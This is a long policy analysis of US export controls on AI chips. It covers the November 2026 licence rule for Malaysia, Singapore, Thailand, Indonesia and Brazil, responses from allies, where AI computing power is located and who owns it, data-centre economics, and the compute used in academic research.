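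Prices are the stronger evidence. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than those going to the United States, and the average jumped in 2026. An average that high is hard to reach without a large share of AI servers. Some could in principle contain H200 chips licensed for China, but those chips had to go through the United States for testing, so Malaysia would be an odd route.

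At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight chips, the total of 220,000 chips would need about 440 MW. The trade statistics therefore account for less than a third of the 1,500 MW. The chips for the rest could have arrived in earlier years or by other routes, but an outsider would have to rely on SemiAnalysis's private data for evidence of them.

Nanos and colleagues also believe that the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. If they are right, licences for five foreign countries would not cover the largest source.

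Grunewald's "almost half" of China's computing power includes both smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which usually needed no licence before November 2026. If rented chips make up 23% of the total, smuggled chips would account for roughly another quarter.

### Loans, shipments and cancelled business

On 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, Teoh reported that banks had stopped work on about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. One investment banker said that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". Bankers expected delays of up to six months, until the US government made its position clear. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data-centre business, had lost 5.5 billion ringgit that week, an eighth of its market value, as investors wondered how much of its capacity Megaspeed used.

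Shares fell again after the announcement. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company that investors treat as a data-centre stock, dropped by as much as 19% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

Equipment then became harder to get. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't ship servers already on order. If the halt includes orders from American companies, it goes further than the rule, which exempts them. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

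SemiAnalysis also tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a digest of its article. The digest doesn't break down the sum, so it is unclear whether it refers to multi-year contracts, annual revenue or hardware, or how much of it belongs to the five listed countries. Delayed business may also come back, so the whole sum can't be treated as investment that South-East Asia has lost.

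None of these reports names a cancelled data centre. The gloomiest forecast comes from Mustaffa's Shanghai-based source, who thinks up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". Operators had reserved about half of some large power contracts for Chinese clients, so the forecast amounts to assuming that nobody replaces them. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, thinks investors have become more selective but haven't left. He expects trouble mainly for projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply.

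Data centres with other customers should do better, and those that only run TikTok's or Alibaba's recommendations may qualify for the rule's exception. For the rest, much depends on how BIS handles applications from operators that already have Chinese customers and need a licence by 17 February 2027. Garcia Herrero also expects the outcome to depend on US-China talks before the two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January.

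Banks would share the losses with the operators. Syndicated loans, which several banks make together, have provided $48 billion for South-East Asian data centres since 2023. Banks from the region supplied 31% of that, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Garcia Herrero can trace only $3.6 billion from Chinese and South-East Asian banks to projects that get over 80% of their revenue from Chinese-linked business, but the data are scarce. Chinese banks are more exposed through ByteDance itself. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan that reportedly finances the company's data centres in the region.

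### Will American companies take the space?

American cloud companies are the obvious replacement for Chinese tenants because their suppliers don't need a licence. The rule may therefore shift the region's computing power towards American companies even if total capacity keeps growing.

American owners of data centres are less comfortable. Garcia Herrero reports that the private-equity firms behind four of the region's ten largest operators are considering sales. They would have to find buyers while investors are reassessing what a data centre with Chinese tenants is worth.

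On 20 November Donald Trump told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," and threatened American companies that build abroad with "tremendous penalties". He gave no details and said he hadn't briefed his officials. Taken literally, his threat would discourage the companies that the BIS rule favours.

The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that American cloud companies could move at most about 36% of their overseas capacity home, because some customers need nearby servers, some countries' laws require local ones, and the United States is short of electricity. Kenanga calculates that this would affect about 10% of Malaysia's data-centre pipeline, which implies that American cloud companies account for somewhat more than a quarter of it. Xinhua reports that Kenanga considers a slowdown possible but a complete withdrawal unlikely.

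### Why is Brazil on the list?

There is much less evidence against Brazil. Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that BIS names no Brazilian company and describes no case of diversion there. He regards the listing as preventive.

Chinese investment is one possible reason BIS listed Brazil. ByteDance has a data-centre project in the north-eastern state of Ceará, and Souza's *Data center no Brasil* uses the project to explain why the rule matters to a country that wants to sell computing power abroad. But BIS didn't need to list Brazil to control that site, because the restriction on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide.

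The listing adds a burden for Brazilian buyers who have no Chinese customers. BIS may have wanted to stop smugglers from moving to Brazil once it became difficult to operate in South-East Asia, but that reason would also apply to many countries it left off the list.

The rules affect two Brazilian policies. The government's Redata programme offers incentives for data centres, but a Brazilian company that qualifies may now have to wait for an American licence before it can use them. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing also plans to spend about 1 billion reais on supercomputing for AI, which could require thousands of advanced chips. Queiroz notes that public institutions are not exempt from the licence requirement. The government could therefore approve the budget and choose a supplier but be unable to take delivery of the chips.

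### How the five governments replied

Malaysia, which has the most to lose, has mostly cooperated. Its investment agency is telling operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies. The trade ministry is checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of its chips and, if so, whether that was legal. It also plans to notify all 117 approved projects of Washington's requirements once it officially receives them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government has also used firmer language, such as Anwar's refusal to limit Chinese companies, but has so far not threatened to obstruct the rule.

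Singapore's ministries said they were reviewing the rule and discussing its scope with American officials. They want to find ways for Singaporean companies and legitimate foreign businesses to keep "trusted access" to advanced chips, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports. The article includes no reply from Indonesia or Thailand. Singapore had complained on 12 November that it received little information or help from its American counterparts during the 2025 investigation, so the two countries' cooperation on Megaspeed was less smooth than the joint inspection suggests.

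On 17 November, Brazil's government was still assessing the impact of US restrictions on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

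## How did India, Israel, Switzerland and the excluded EU members respond?

BIS lifted the caps for all of these partners at once in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. None of them had negotiated a move out of the middle tier, and no buyer had yet needed a licence under the caps. India and Switzerland obtained large numbers of chips through programmes they had started before the rule. The EU's biggest plan for AI data centres had not reached construction by mid-2026.

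### Do they need licences now?

Ordinary buyers in India, Switzerland and the excluded EU members do not need a licence solely because of their location. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of country groups, places none of these countries in a D group, and none is among the five that BIS added in November 2026.

The supplement doesn't list Cyprus as arms-embargoed, although Gibson Dunn did in January 2025. Under a footnote, the State Department's embargo list prevails if the two lists differ, so a seller should check both.

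Israel's position depends on the exclusion for countries in groups A:5 and A:6, which spared it the licence requirement that its listings in the D groups would otherwise have triggered. *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, an official online copy of the regulations, still contained this exclusion in June 2026, but only for the weaker data-centre chips in class 3A090.b. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for the stronger chips had no such exclusion.

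Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as restoring the "prior license requirements" for the D groups. If BIS restored them in full, the exclusion for A:6 came back too, and Israeli buyers need no licence. BIS doesn't mention the exclusion in its summary of the rule, so a supplier would be wise to check the amended section before shipping.

BIS added Singapore and Brazil to the licence list even though each is in at least one A group, so membership of such a group doesn't protect a country from a new requirement.

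### Two kinds of EU member

The European Commission objected on the day of the rule's release. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said they were concerned about limits on selected member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. They had already raised their concerns with the outgoing administration and hoped to discuss them with the next one.

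The complaint's main legal basis was the single market, in which goods are supposed to move between member states as freely as within one country. Rhodium Group also said the tiers fractured the EU's internal market. A French cloud company could buy chips freely for a data centre in Lyon but not for one in Kraków. The split affected where chips could be installed more than who could use them, since a researcher in Warsaw could still log in to a computer in Finland.

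Washington had also grouped the same countries differently only six weeks earlier. In December 2024 BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment bound for China, but exempted foreign-made equipment shipped from certain partner countries. According to Rhodium Group, those partners included Switzerland and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. BIS had therefore just trusted 15 of the 17 EU members it capped in January to police their own exports of chipmaking equipment to China. It left South Korea off the equipment list but exempted it from the chip caps.

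The December list makes it harder to attribute the caps on Poland or Switzerland to general distrust of their export controls, although the two lists served different purposes and a country can control its machinery exports well while tracking servers poorly.

Poland's consultations with Washington brought it no promotion, as the Biden administration had less than a week left when it agreed to them.

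### The AI gigafactories

The Commission launched its gigafactory programme in February 2025, four weeks after the Diffusion Rule. It planned a €20 billion fund to support several very large AI data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

One gigafactory filled with GB200s would match the Stargate Abilene campus in Texas and exceed a middle-tier country's cap, at five times the limit. A locally based operator in France or Germany could have bought the chips freely, but one in Poland or Portugal would have needed validated status and would have had to wait until late 2026 for a large enough allowance. If BIS had enforced the rule, the Commission would have had a strong practical reason to put the first sites in exempted member states.

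It never had to make that choice. In June 2025, a month after BIS dropped the rule, the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in gigafactories. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the Commission's progress with that of Abilene, which received its first Nvidia chips that same month. By December, Abilene was running roughly the number of chips planned for one gigafactory, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. The Commission then delayed the call, and construction had not begun on any gigafactory by June 2026.

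American chip rules can't explain this delay. For most of that period, companies in every member state could order the chips without a licence.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments in general should subsidise data centres less and work harder to get them built quickly. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $543 million over its lifetime, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. They acknowledge that the exact figures depend on many contestable assumptions. The comparison also omits the computing power under European control that European governments want from the programme. But a gigafactory that opens two years late would give them only weak control, particularly if its owners still need American chips.

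Demand for that control seems to have grown after the rule. CNAS noted in July 2025 that even close allies were calling for computing power that did not come from the United States, and cited a European industry coalition that wanted the EU to start by buying local. The caps were one of several disputes between Washington and Europe at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the demand they caused.

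### Did excluded members lose projects to exempted ones?

There is no clear case of a company rejecting a data centre site because of the caps. The caps were a threat for only four months, from January to May 2025, and data centres in most of the countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied take two to three years to go from approval to operation. A company that dropped Warsaw from its shortlist in those months would have had little reason to announce it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

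The model gives a rough idea of the losses a cautious investor might have feared. A three-month delay costs the 100 MW American site $178 million, and a six-month delay $353 million. If a licence for a similar site in Poland had taken as long as the early ones for the Emirates, the wait alone could have offset substantial savings from cheap land or tax relief.

An exempted country could still be slow for other reasons. Germany has the longest timelines of the ten countries in the model and ranks last. Italy, also exempted, had no major publicly known cluster of AI chips in operation by June 2026. An investor who left Poland for either country because of the caps might have lost more time than getting a licence would have taken.

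### India bought chips and courted American companies

India had some reason to expect better treatment in January 2025. For another broad class of items that BIS controls for regional stability, the regulations in eCFR require a licence for every destination except India and the countries in group A:1. BIS had therefore already exempted India alongside closer partners, although it kept the licence requirement for some thermal cameras and space items.

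The Indian government sought chips in two ways. At home, it set up a shared pool of chips for start-ups, universities and public bodies under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet had approved in March 2024. Private companies own the chips, although the pool is often described as a national purchase. The government selects the suppliers and subsidises the price users pay.

On 30 January 2025, two weeks after the Diffusion Rule appeared, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that India had chosen suppliers for about 18,700 processors, most of them H100s. If each had counted as an H100, they would have used about 37% of India's cap. By the end of May the total had grown to more than 34,000, or 68% of the cap on the same assumption. The public programme could have gone ahead under the Diffusion Rule, but it would have left little of the cap for Indian companies buying on ordinary licences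 until the end of 2027.

India put AI infrastructure on the agenda of its talks with Washington. When Narendra Modi met Donald Trump in February 2025, the two governments promised a roadmap for building large-scale American AI infrastructure in India. A year later, their joint statement on an interim trade deal listed graphics processors among the goods they wanted to trade more. The statement was useful to Nvidia as a sign of future sales, but it gave India no new permission to buy chips, because Indian buyers had already been free of the caps for nine months.

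American companies then announced sites far larger than the public pool. In October 2025 Google said it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, including a gigawatt-scale data centre. In December Microsoft announced plans to spend $17.5 billion in the country by 2029. The Indian company Reliance has also announced gigawatt-scale data centres in Jamnagar, in the west.

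The Diffusion Rule would have made the Google site very difficult to fill. At 2 kW per chip, a gigawatt can power 500,000 GB200s, which have the same TPP as about 1.26 million H100s. Under the 7% limit for universal validated end users, Google would have needed the equivalent of 18 million H100s worldwide to fill the site. Dropping the rule therefore mattered much more for hosting American companies than for India's own programme.

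India also has commercial advantages that don't depend on the US government's favour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank it fifth of ten countries as a data centre location, and calculate that it would rise to second if building there took a year less.

In July 2025 CNAS recommended tailored partnerships with India and Brazil, describing both as emerging technology economies with strong AI ambitions. Sixteen months later BIS put Brazil but not India on its licence list. BIS didn't explain how it had compared the two.

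### What Switzerland and Israel stood to lose

Switzerland already had a large cluster when BIS announced the caps. In September 2024, the national supercomputing centre in Lugano had inaugurated Alps, a research computer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200s. Each GH200 contains an AI chip of the same generation as the H100, and the chips in Alps have a combined TPP of about 170 million. They would not have counted towards the Swiss cap because they were in place before 2025.

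A second computer as powerful as Alps would have taken more than a fifth of the country's cap, and the centre would have had to compete for it with every Swiss bank, drug company and cloud provider that needed a licence. The small-order exception would have helped little, because at 1,699 H100s a year the centre would have needed more than six years to import that much computing power.

Much of the complaint in Israel was about fairness. The Jewish Press (2025) wrote that companies and research institutions would have to justify their imports and wait for American approval, even though Israelis had played a large part in developing the chips. Tom's Hardware's *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license* pointed out that Israeli buyers might need a licence for Gaudi 3, a processor that Intel had developed in Israel.

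That was a real possibility, since the rules take no account of where engineers designed a chip.

However, the warning about research institutions was too broad. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that universities and research organisations could use the small-order exception, and few of their laboratories would have exceeded its yearly limit.

Israeli firms that wanted large clusters of their own had the most to lose. Ynetnews' *Israeli companies to suffer under new US restrictions on semiconductor sales* also mentioned the defence industry, though it mistakenly put Israel in the third tier, with the arms-embargoed countries. Defence companies cannot easily replace missing chips by renting computing power abroad, because they may not be able to send secret data to a foreign data centre.

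### Which strategies produced chips?

| Strategy | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for exemption | Poland and the European Commission | Consultations for Poland, but no change to the list |
| Buying early | Switzerland's Alps | 10,752 chips in place before the caps |
| Pooling chips from local suppliers | IndiaAI Mission | More than 34,000 processors in the programme by May 2025 |
| Hosting American-owned sites | Google in Visakhapatnam | A $15 billion plan, announced in October 2025 |
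| Building large domestic sites with public support | EU gigafactories | 76 expressions of interest, with no construction by June 2026 |

The Swiss and Indian programmes obtained the most hardware, helped by an early start. Both governments had decided to buy before they knew about the tiers, and neither needed an exemption for what it bought, so neither programme should be counted as a successful response to the caps.

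Lobbying won no country a better place on the list, but protests from the Commission and Poland may have helped to remove the caps for everyone, including countries that had not objected. The allies probably deserve only modest credit, given the pressure from Nvidia and Oracle and the administration's plans for the Gulf.

Hosting American companies could eventually bring in far more computing power than any of the other strategies, and the announcements in India are the best example. It also exposes the host to politics in Washington. India needs no licence under the November rule, but that month Trump threatened to penalise American companies for building data centres abroad and made no exception for India.

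## Does exemption explain where AI computing power is located?

Exemption explains very little about where AI computing power is located. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's total, and the 18 allies it exempted in January 2025, China and all other countries share the rest. Some of these allies have attracted large sites and others almost none, although all of them could buy the same chips. How quickly a developer can build a site and connect it to electricity seems to matter more.

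### Where the chips are

The newest worldwide estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI can use customs records to work out which countries receive them. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026, and about 10% was in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries, exempted or not, had the remaining 18% or so.

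The concentration is increasing. The United States took 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to 何's (2026) Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule a year earlier, so the United States evidently didn't need the caps to keep most new chips in the country.

Other counts give similar results, though they measure different things:

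| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI computing clusters (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | 2025 | About 75% | 14% | Under 5% (EU only) |
| Computing power added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | No figure |
| Electrical capacity of AI data centres (Europe 2031) | 2026 | No figure | 11.5% | About 5% |

The last row comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a collection of scenarios about Europe and AI. Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing power, because its chips do less work per unit of electricity. Measured in H100 equivalents, its share falls to around 5%. Similarly, 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because export controls leave it dependent on weaker chips. The effect of being denied chips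 is therefore fairly easy to see in the data, but the effect of being exempted is not.

China's share is also the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using an earlier set of Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Smuggling makes the count even harder. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

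Epoch also counts individual data centres, using satellite images and permits. This method shows exactly where the machines are, but it covers only part of the world's capacity. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July 2026 Epoch's list had just over 60 sites with about 27% of the world's AI computing power. By September it had 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Coverage can't have grown that fast through construction alone, so Epoch must have added many sites that already existed.

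By November the list had 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. According to Epoch AI, the five largest are in the United States, led by SpaceXAI's 1,246 MW Colossus 2 in Memphis. Five states (Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa) have 37 of the 99. The list relies on permits, so it probably covers American sites better than foreign ones, but the customs data don't have that bias and lead to much the same conclusion.

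### Who owns them?

The Diffusion Rule's exemption depended on both the buyer's headquarters and the data centre's location, but statistics usually cover only one of the two.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries are linked to them, either through companies headquartered there or through production on their territory. The two kinds of link can differ widely. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but activity on Swiss territory is linked to only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, and activity on Vietnamese territory to four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

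Ownership of AI chips is about as concentrated as their location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. The remaining 29% includes everything owned by Chinese companies and by other American companies such as SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, so companies from the 18 exempted allies own only part of it.

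Owners and users also differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models don't own the chips they use.

The American cloud company CoreWeave, for example, owns about 20,000 B200s in a data centre near Kristiansand in Norway, and leases the building from Bulk Infrastructure. The site counts towards Norway's share of computing power by location and America's by ownership. It may well be training or running an American model. Epoch lists OpenAI as a possible user, but marks this as speculative.

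Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government hosting a data centre, as Norway's does, can tax the operator, require it to work with local partners and enforce rules on where data are kept. It can also bargain more effectively with a company that has already invested in the country. They suggest that a country or bloc with a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could gain some of the leverage that oil producers have, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

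A host country's power over foreign-owned computing hardware is mostly the power to shut it down. Norway could cut the electricity to CoreWeave's machines, but it couldn't easily run them without the company's cooperation.

### The exempted allies compared

The 18 exempted allies as a group have not done noticeably better than other countries, as they should have if exemption mattered a great deal. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a quarter of its economic output. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of computing power in early 2025 at 6–7%, so the share has fallen while almost every European buyer could order chips without a licence.

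In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in three exempted countries, Australia, Italy and South Korea. They also wrote that Europe's major reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses.

The finding on Australia is probably out of date. A copy of Epoch's site data published by Globaia (2026) lists a Melbourne data centre with 18,400 GB300s as operating since August. The start date is an estimate from analysts who counted 53 cooling units on the roof in May, up from 30 the previous October, and judged that the building needed another three months. The data centre draws 41 MW, and its chips have a combined TPP of about 1.1 billion, which is 1.4 times a middle-tier country's cap. Exemption would therefore have benefited Australia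 if BIS had ever applied the caps to other countries.

The large projects that Europe 2031 lists in Italy and South Korea are all planned: one site of more than 500 MW in Italy, and two in South Korea of 3 GW and 1 GW.

Most of Europe's existing AI computing power is in the Nordic countries. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden were all exempted, which is consistent with exemption attracting data centres, but they also have cool weather, plenty of renewable electricity and governments that offered low energy taxes, fast permits or investment in the grid. Germany and Italy, which were also exempted but lack those advantages, have attracted much less computing power for their size.

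France expects to catch up, and if companies build everything they have announced, it will have 37% of Europe's AI capacity by 2031, compared with 9% each for Norway and Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the French government has identified twelve sites with land permits in place, and four more near power stations where a grid connection is almost immediate. Some of the money comes from the middle tier, including from the Emirati fund MGX, which is backing a joint venture in France worth more than $30 billion. Under the Diffusion Rule, a site near Paris would not automatically have qualified for the exemption if MGX had controlled the company that bought the chips.

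British developers wait longer for a grid connection. Connecting a data centre takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of the country. The government's AI Growth Zones are supposed to cut the wait by up to five years. For Japan, Europe 2031 mentions only plans, of several hundred megawatts per site.

Some of Europe's largest projects are in countries that the Diffusion Rule would have capped. Portugal has plans for a site of about 1 GW and Romania for one of more than 500 MW. At 2 kW per chip, the Portuguese site would hold 500,000 GB200s, or 25 times the national cap. Its developers can plan on that scale because the cap no longer exists, though they may not build it.

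DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, already draws 473 MW, more than ten times as much as CoreWeave's Norwegian site or the one in Melbourne. An earlier version of Epoch AI's list ranked it fifth in the world by power. This one campus in a middle-tier country is therefore larger than any site known to be running in several of the exempted countries.

### A model of where data centres pay off

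Phillips-Robins and colleagues built their financial model to find out why some countries attract more data centres than others. In each of ten countries, a large cloud company builds a hypothetical 100 MW site from scratch with its own cash, fills it with GB200 systems and runs it for twelve years. The researchers estimate the revenue, subtract the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and tax, and add the site's remaining value at the end. They value the US site at about $10 billion.

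They then changed one assumption at a time. For the American site, the losses were:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

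The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a six-month delay postpones about $1.2 billion of revenue. The company still earns most of that money later, which reduces the loss to $353 million.

Electricity costs under 5% of revenue in the model's basic case, so it matters less than people tend to assume. Land and labour also matter less, because about 80% of the investment goes on computing equipment.

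The results by country follow the construction times closely:

| Country | Under the Diffusion Rule | Months from approval to running chips | Rank by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Middle tier | 22 | 1 |
| United States | Home country | 24 | 2 |
| Canada, Finland | Exempted | About 24 to 36 | 3 and 4 |
| India | Middle tier | About 24 to 36 | 5 |
| Australia, France | Exempted | About 24 to 36 | Between 6 and 9 |
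| United Kingdom | Exempted | 34 | Between 6 and 9 |
| South Korea | Exempted | 40 | Between 6 and 9 |
| Germany | Exempted | 42 | 10 |

The two middle-tier countries rank first and fifth, and five of the seven exempted ones rank below both. On these numbers, BIS would have made it harder to build data centres in two of the more attractive countries while exempting some of the least attractive. BIS was trying to protect national security, not to maximise the returns on data centres, so this isn't a criticism in itself.

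The ranks are approximate because the gaps are small (the Emirates lead the United States by only 3.5%) and a few months can change the order. If American projects sped up by nine months, the United States would move into first place. Timelines also vary widely between projects. OpenAI had the first 147 MW of its Abilene campus running in 13 months, while the company Colt needed six years after buying the land to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai. The researchers leave out much of the early work on land and planning. Their base case also excludes the war with Iran, and in their long-war scenario the Emirates drop to sixth.

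The model also covers costs in more detail than customers, although demand affects a site's value more than location does. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to that value. Demand probably helps to explain the American lead. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. For most uses of AI today, the time a request takes to cross an ocean hardly matters, so these companies can serve a customer in Lisbon or Seoul from Texas.

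### What would a six-month licence wait cost?

The researchers don't list export licences among the model's inputs. They model the same GB200s in every country, so in effect they assume that a company in Abu Dhabi can get its chips as soon as the building is ready. Companies building in Poland or India could assume this for nearly the whole period since 2022, but those in the Emirates could not before July 2026. The Emirati figure of 22 months is based on completed and announced projects, so it may include some time spent waiting for licences, but it leaves out projects that never got one.

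The model can still give a rough estimate of what a licence costs a site's owner. If BIS's decision delayed the opening by six months, the owner would lose about $353 million, or 3.5% of the site's value. That happens to equal the Emirates' whole advantage over the United States. A 100 MW site holds about 50,000 GB200s at 2 kW each. The delay would therefore cost around $7,000 per chip, or about a quarter of a Blackwell chip's purchase price.

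This is closer to an upper limit than a typical cost, at least for a large American cloud company. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a supplier that applied for its licence during construction could wait six months without delaying the project. The Diffusion Rule's one-year licences would have allowed this.

Smaller companies would have had a harder time. In the model, the owner pays out of its own cash flow, but a local cloud company usually borrows. Its bank may refuse to release the money until the licence arrives. The wait would then delay construction, and interest would accumulate on anything the company had already borrowed. Exemption is therefore worth more to a cloud company in Warsaw that relies on loans than to Microsoft.

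Even a full six-month licence wait is short compared with the differences between countries. Adding it to the Emirates' 22 months gives 28 months, 14 fewer than Germany and six fewer than Britain. An investor who cared only about speed would have accepted the wait.

A cap is a different matter, because waiting doesn't help. The 50,000 GB200s in the model's site have a TPP of 2 billion, two and a half times a middle-tier country's cap. A company that wanted to fill the site would have had three options:

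- Become a national validated end user, and wait until April 2026 for a large enough allowance.
- Become a universal validated end user, which would have allowed a site of this size only if the company owned about 1.8 million H100s worldwide.
- Build in an exempted country or the United States.

The Diffusion Rule would have ruled out the site for a company that could not get validated status. The price of a delay therefore understates the effect the tiers could have had if BIS had enforced them for several years.

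### Why the rule's effect is so hard to measure

The obvious way to test this is to compare computing power in the exempted and capped countries before and after January 2025. If it grew faster in the exempted group than earlier trends would suggest, the rule might be the reason.

BIS dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so the rule never treated buyers differently. It could influence decisions only through companies' expectations, and only for four months.

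Any such influence would also take years to appear in the data. A typical American site whose developer got approval in January 2025 would open in January 2027, and a German one in July 2028. Most of the sites in Epoch's data for 2026 therefore come from decisions made before the rule existed.

Meanwhile, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In Globaia's copy of the Epoch data, the listed sites had the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s in January 2025 and 13.9 million in September 2026. One country's entire cap of 50,000 H100s is about 0.4% of that increase, so if the rule had pushed that many chips from Poland to Germany, nobody could detect it in the totals.

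The effect of exemption might be visible in a single country's figures, but those can change sharply in a short time. Australia went from having no major known site to having a sizeable one within a few months because of one new data centre in Melbourne. The result of comparing the 18 exempted countries with about 150 others could depend on when two or three campuses opened.

BIS chose the 18 countries partly for their promising technology industries, and countries with such industries would probably have attracted more data centres even without an exemption.

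Comparing countries can also count the same chips twice. Europe 2031 argues that chip factories are already running close to their limits, so a new data centre in Europe mostly takes chips that would have gone elsewhere. If a company moves an order for 50,000 chips from Warsaw to Berlin, the gap between the two countries widens by 100,000, although the total number of chips in the world stays the same.

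The Gulf would be a better test, because BIS has required licences there since 2023 and in 2025 licensed far fewer chips than the planned sites needed. But it is hard to separate the effect of the licences from the effects of the war, the building schedule and a plan that may have been too ambitious.

### Did companies move their plans in advance?

There is no well-documented case, in the EU or elsewhere, of a company moving a data centre to an exempted country because it expected the caps. The closest is Oracle's complaint about the rule, which threatened its plans in Malaysia.

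The histories of individual sites mostly suggest that exemption does not explain their location. The tiers cannot have prompted the projects in Norway and at Abilene, because both began before the rule was issued in January 2025. The Norwegian building that CoreWeave uses was under construction by January 2024 and opened in July 2025, two months after BIS dropped the rule. At Abilene, the builders must have started before January 2025, because OpenAI's chips were running there by the end of that year and the first phase took at least 13 months.

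The role of exemption is less clear for the Melbourne site. Its owner, Firmus, reported in October 2025 that the first stages of its project were under construction in Melbourne and Tasmania. The company might have chosen Australia partly for its exempted status, but by then a site in India would have needed no licence either, and nothing Firmus has published suggests that American rules influenced the choice.

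Other companies may have waited. A developer considering Portugal and Spain in February 2025 could have held off to see what the new administration would do. Waiting did little harm to a project that was still being planned, and it turned out to be the right decision.

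## Have chip rules changed where AI research is done?

Outside China, there is little sign that chip rules have changed where people do AI research. Most academic projects need so few chips that the Diffusion Rule's caps would not have affected them. A research institute could have trained a respectable national model on chips it bought without a licence. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes far more hardware, but almost nobody outside the United States and China tries to, even in the 18 exempted countries.

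### What a research group uses

The small-order exception would have let any one buyer import the equivalent of 1,699 H100s a year without a licence.

Few academics come near that. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI. This figure is rough because only about a sixth of the papers give a number. The researchers also surveyed authors and could compare their answers with the numbers reported in 140 papers. In 65 of those cases, the authors had used more GPUs than they had reported.

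Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from 13,921 papers at three leading language technology conferences in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median paper used hardware equal to four A100s, with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,000. One year's small-order allowance would have equipped about 1,350 such projects at once.

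Universities share larger machines among many groups. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, puts a typical American campus or regional cluster at a few hundred data-centre GPUs. The table compares this with the larger projects discussed below:

| Work | Hardware | Compared with one year's small-order allowance |
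|---|---|---|
| Median language-technology paper, 2025 | Four A100s or the equivalent | 0.07% |
| American campus cluster | 300 H100s, as an example | 18% |
| Falcon 180B, an Emirati open model | Up to 4,096 A100s | 76% |
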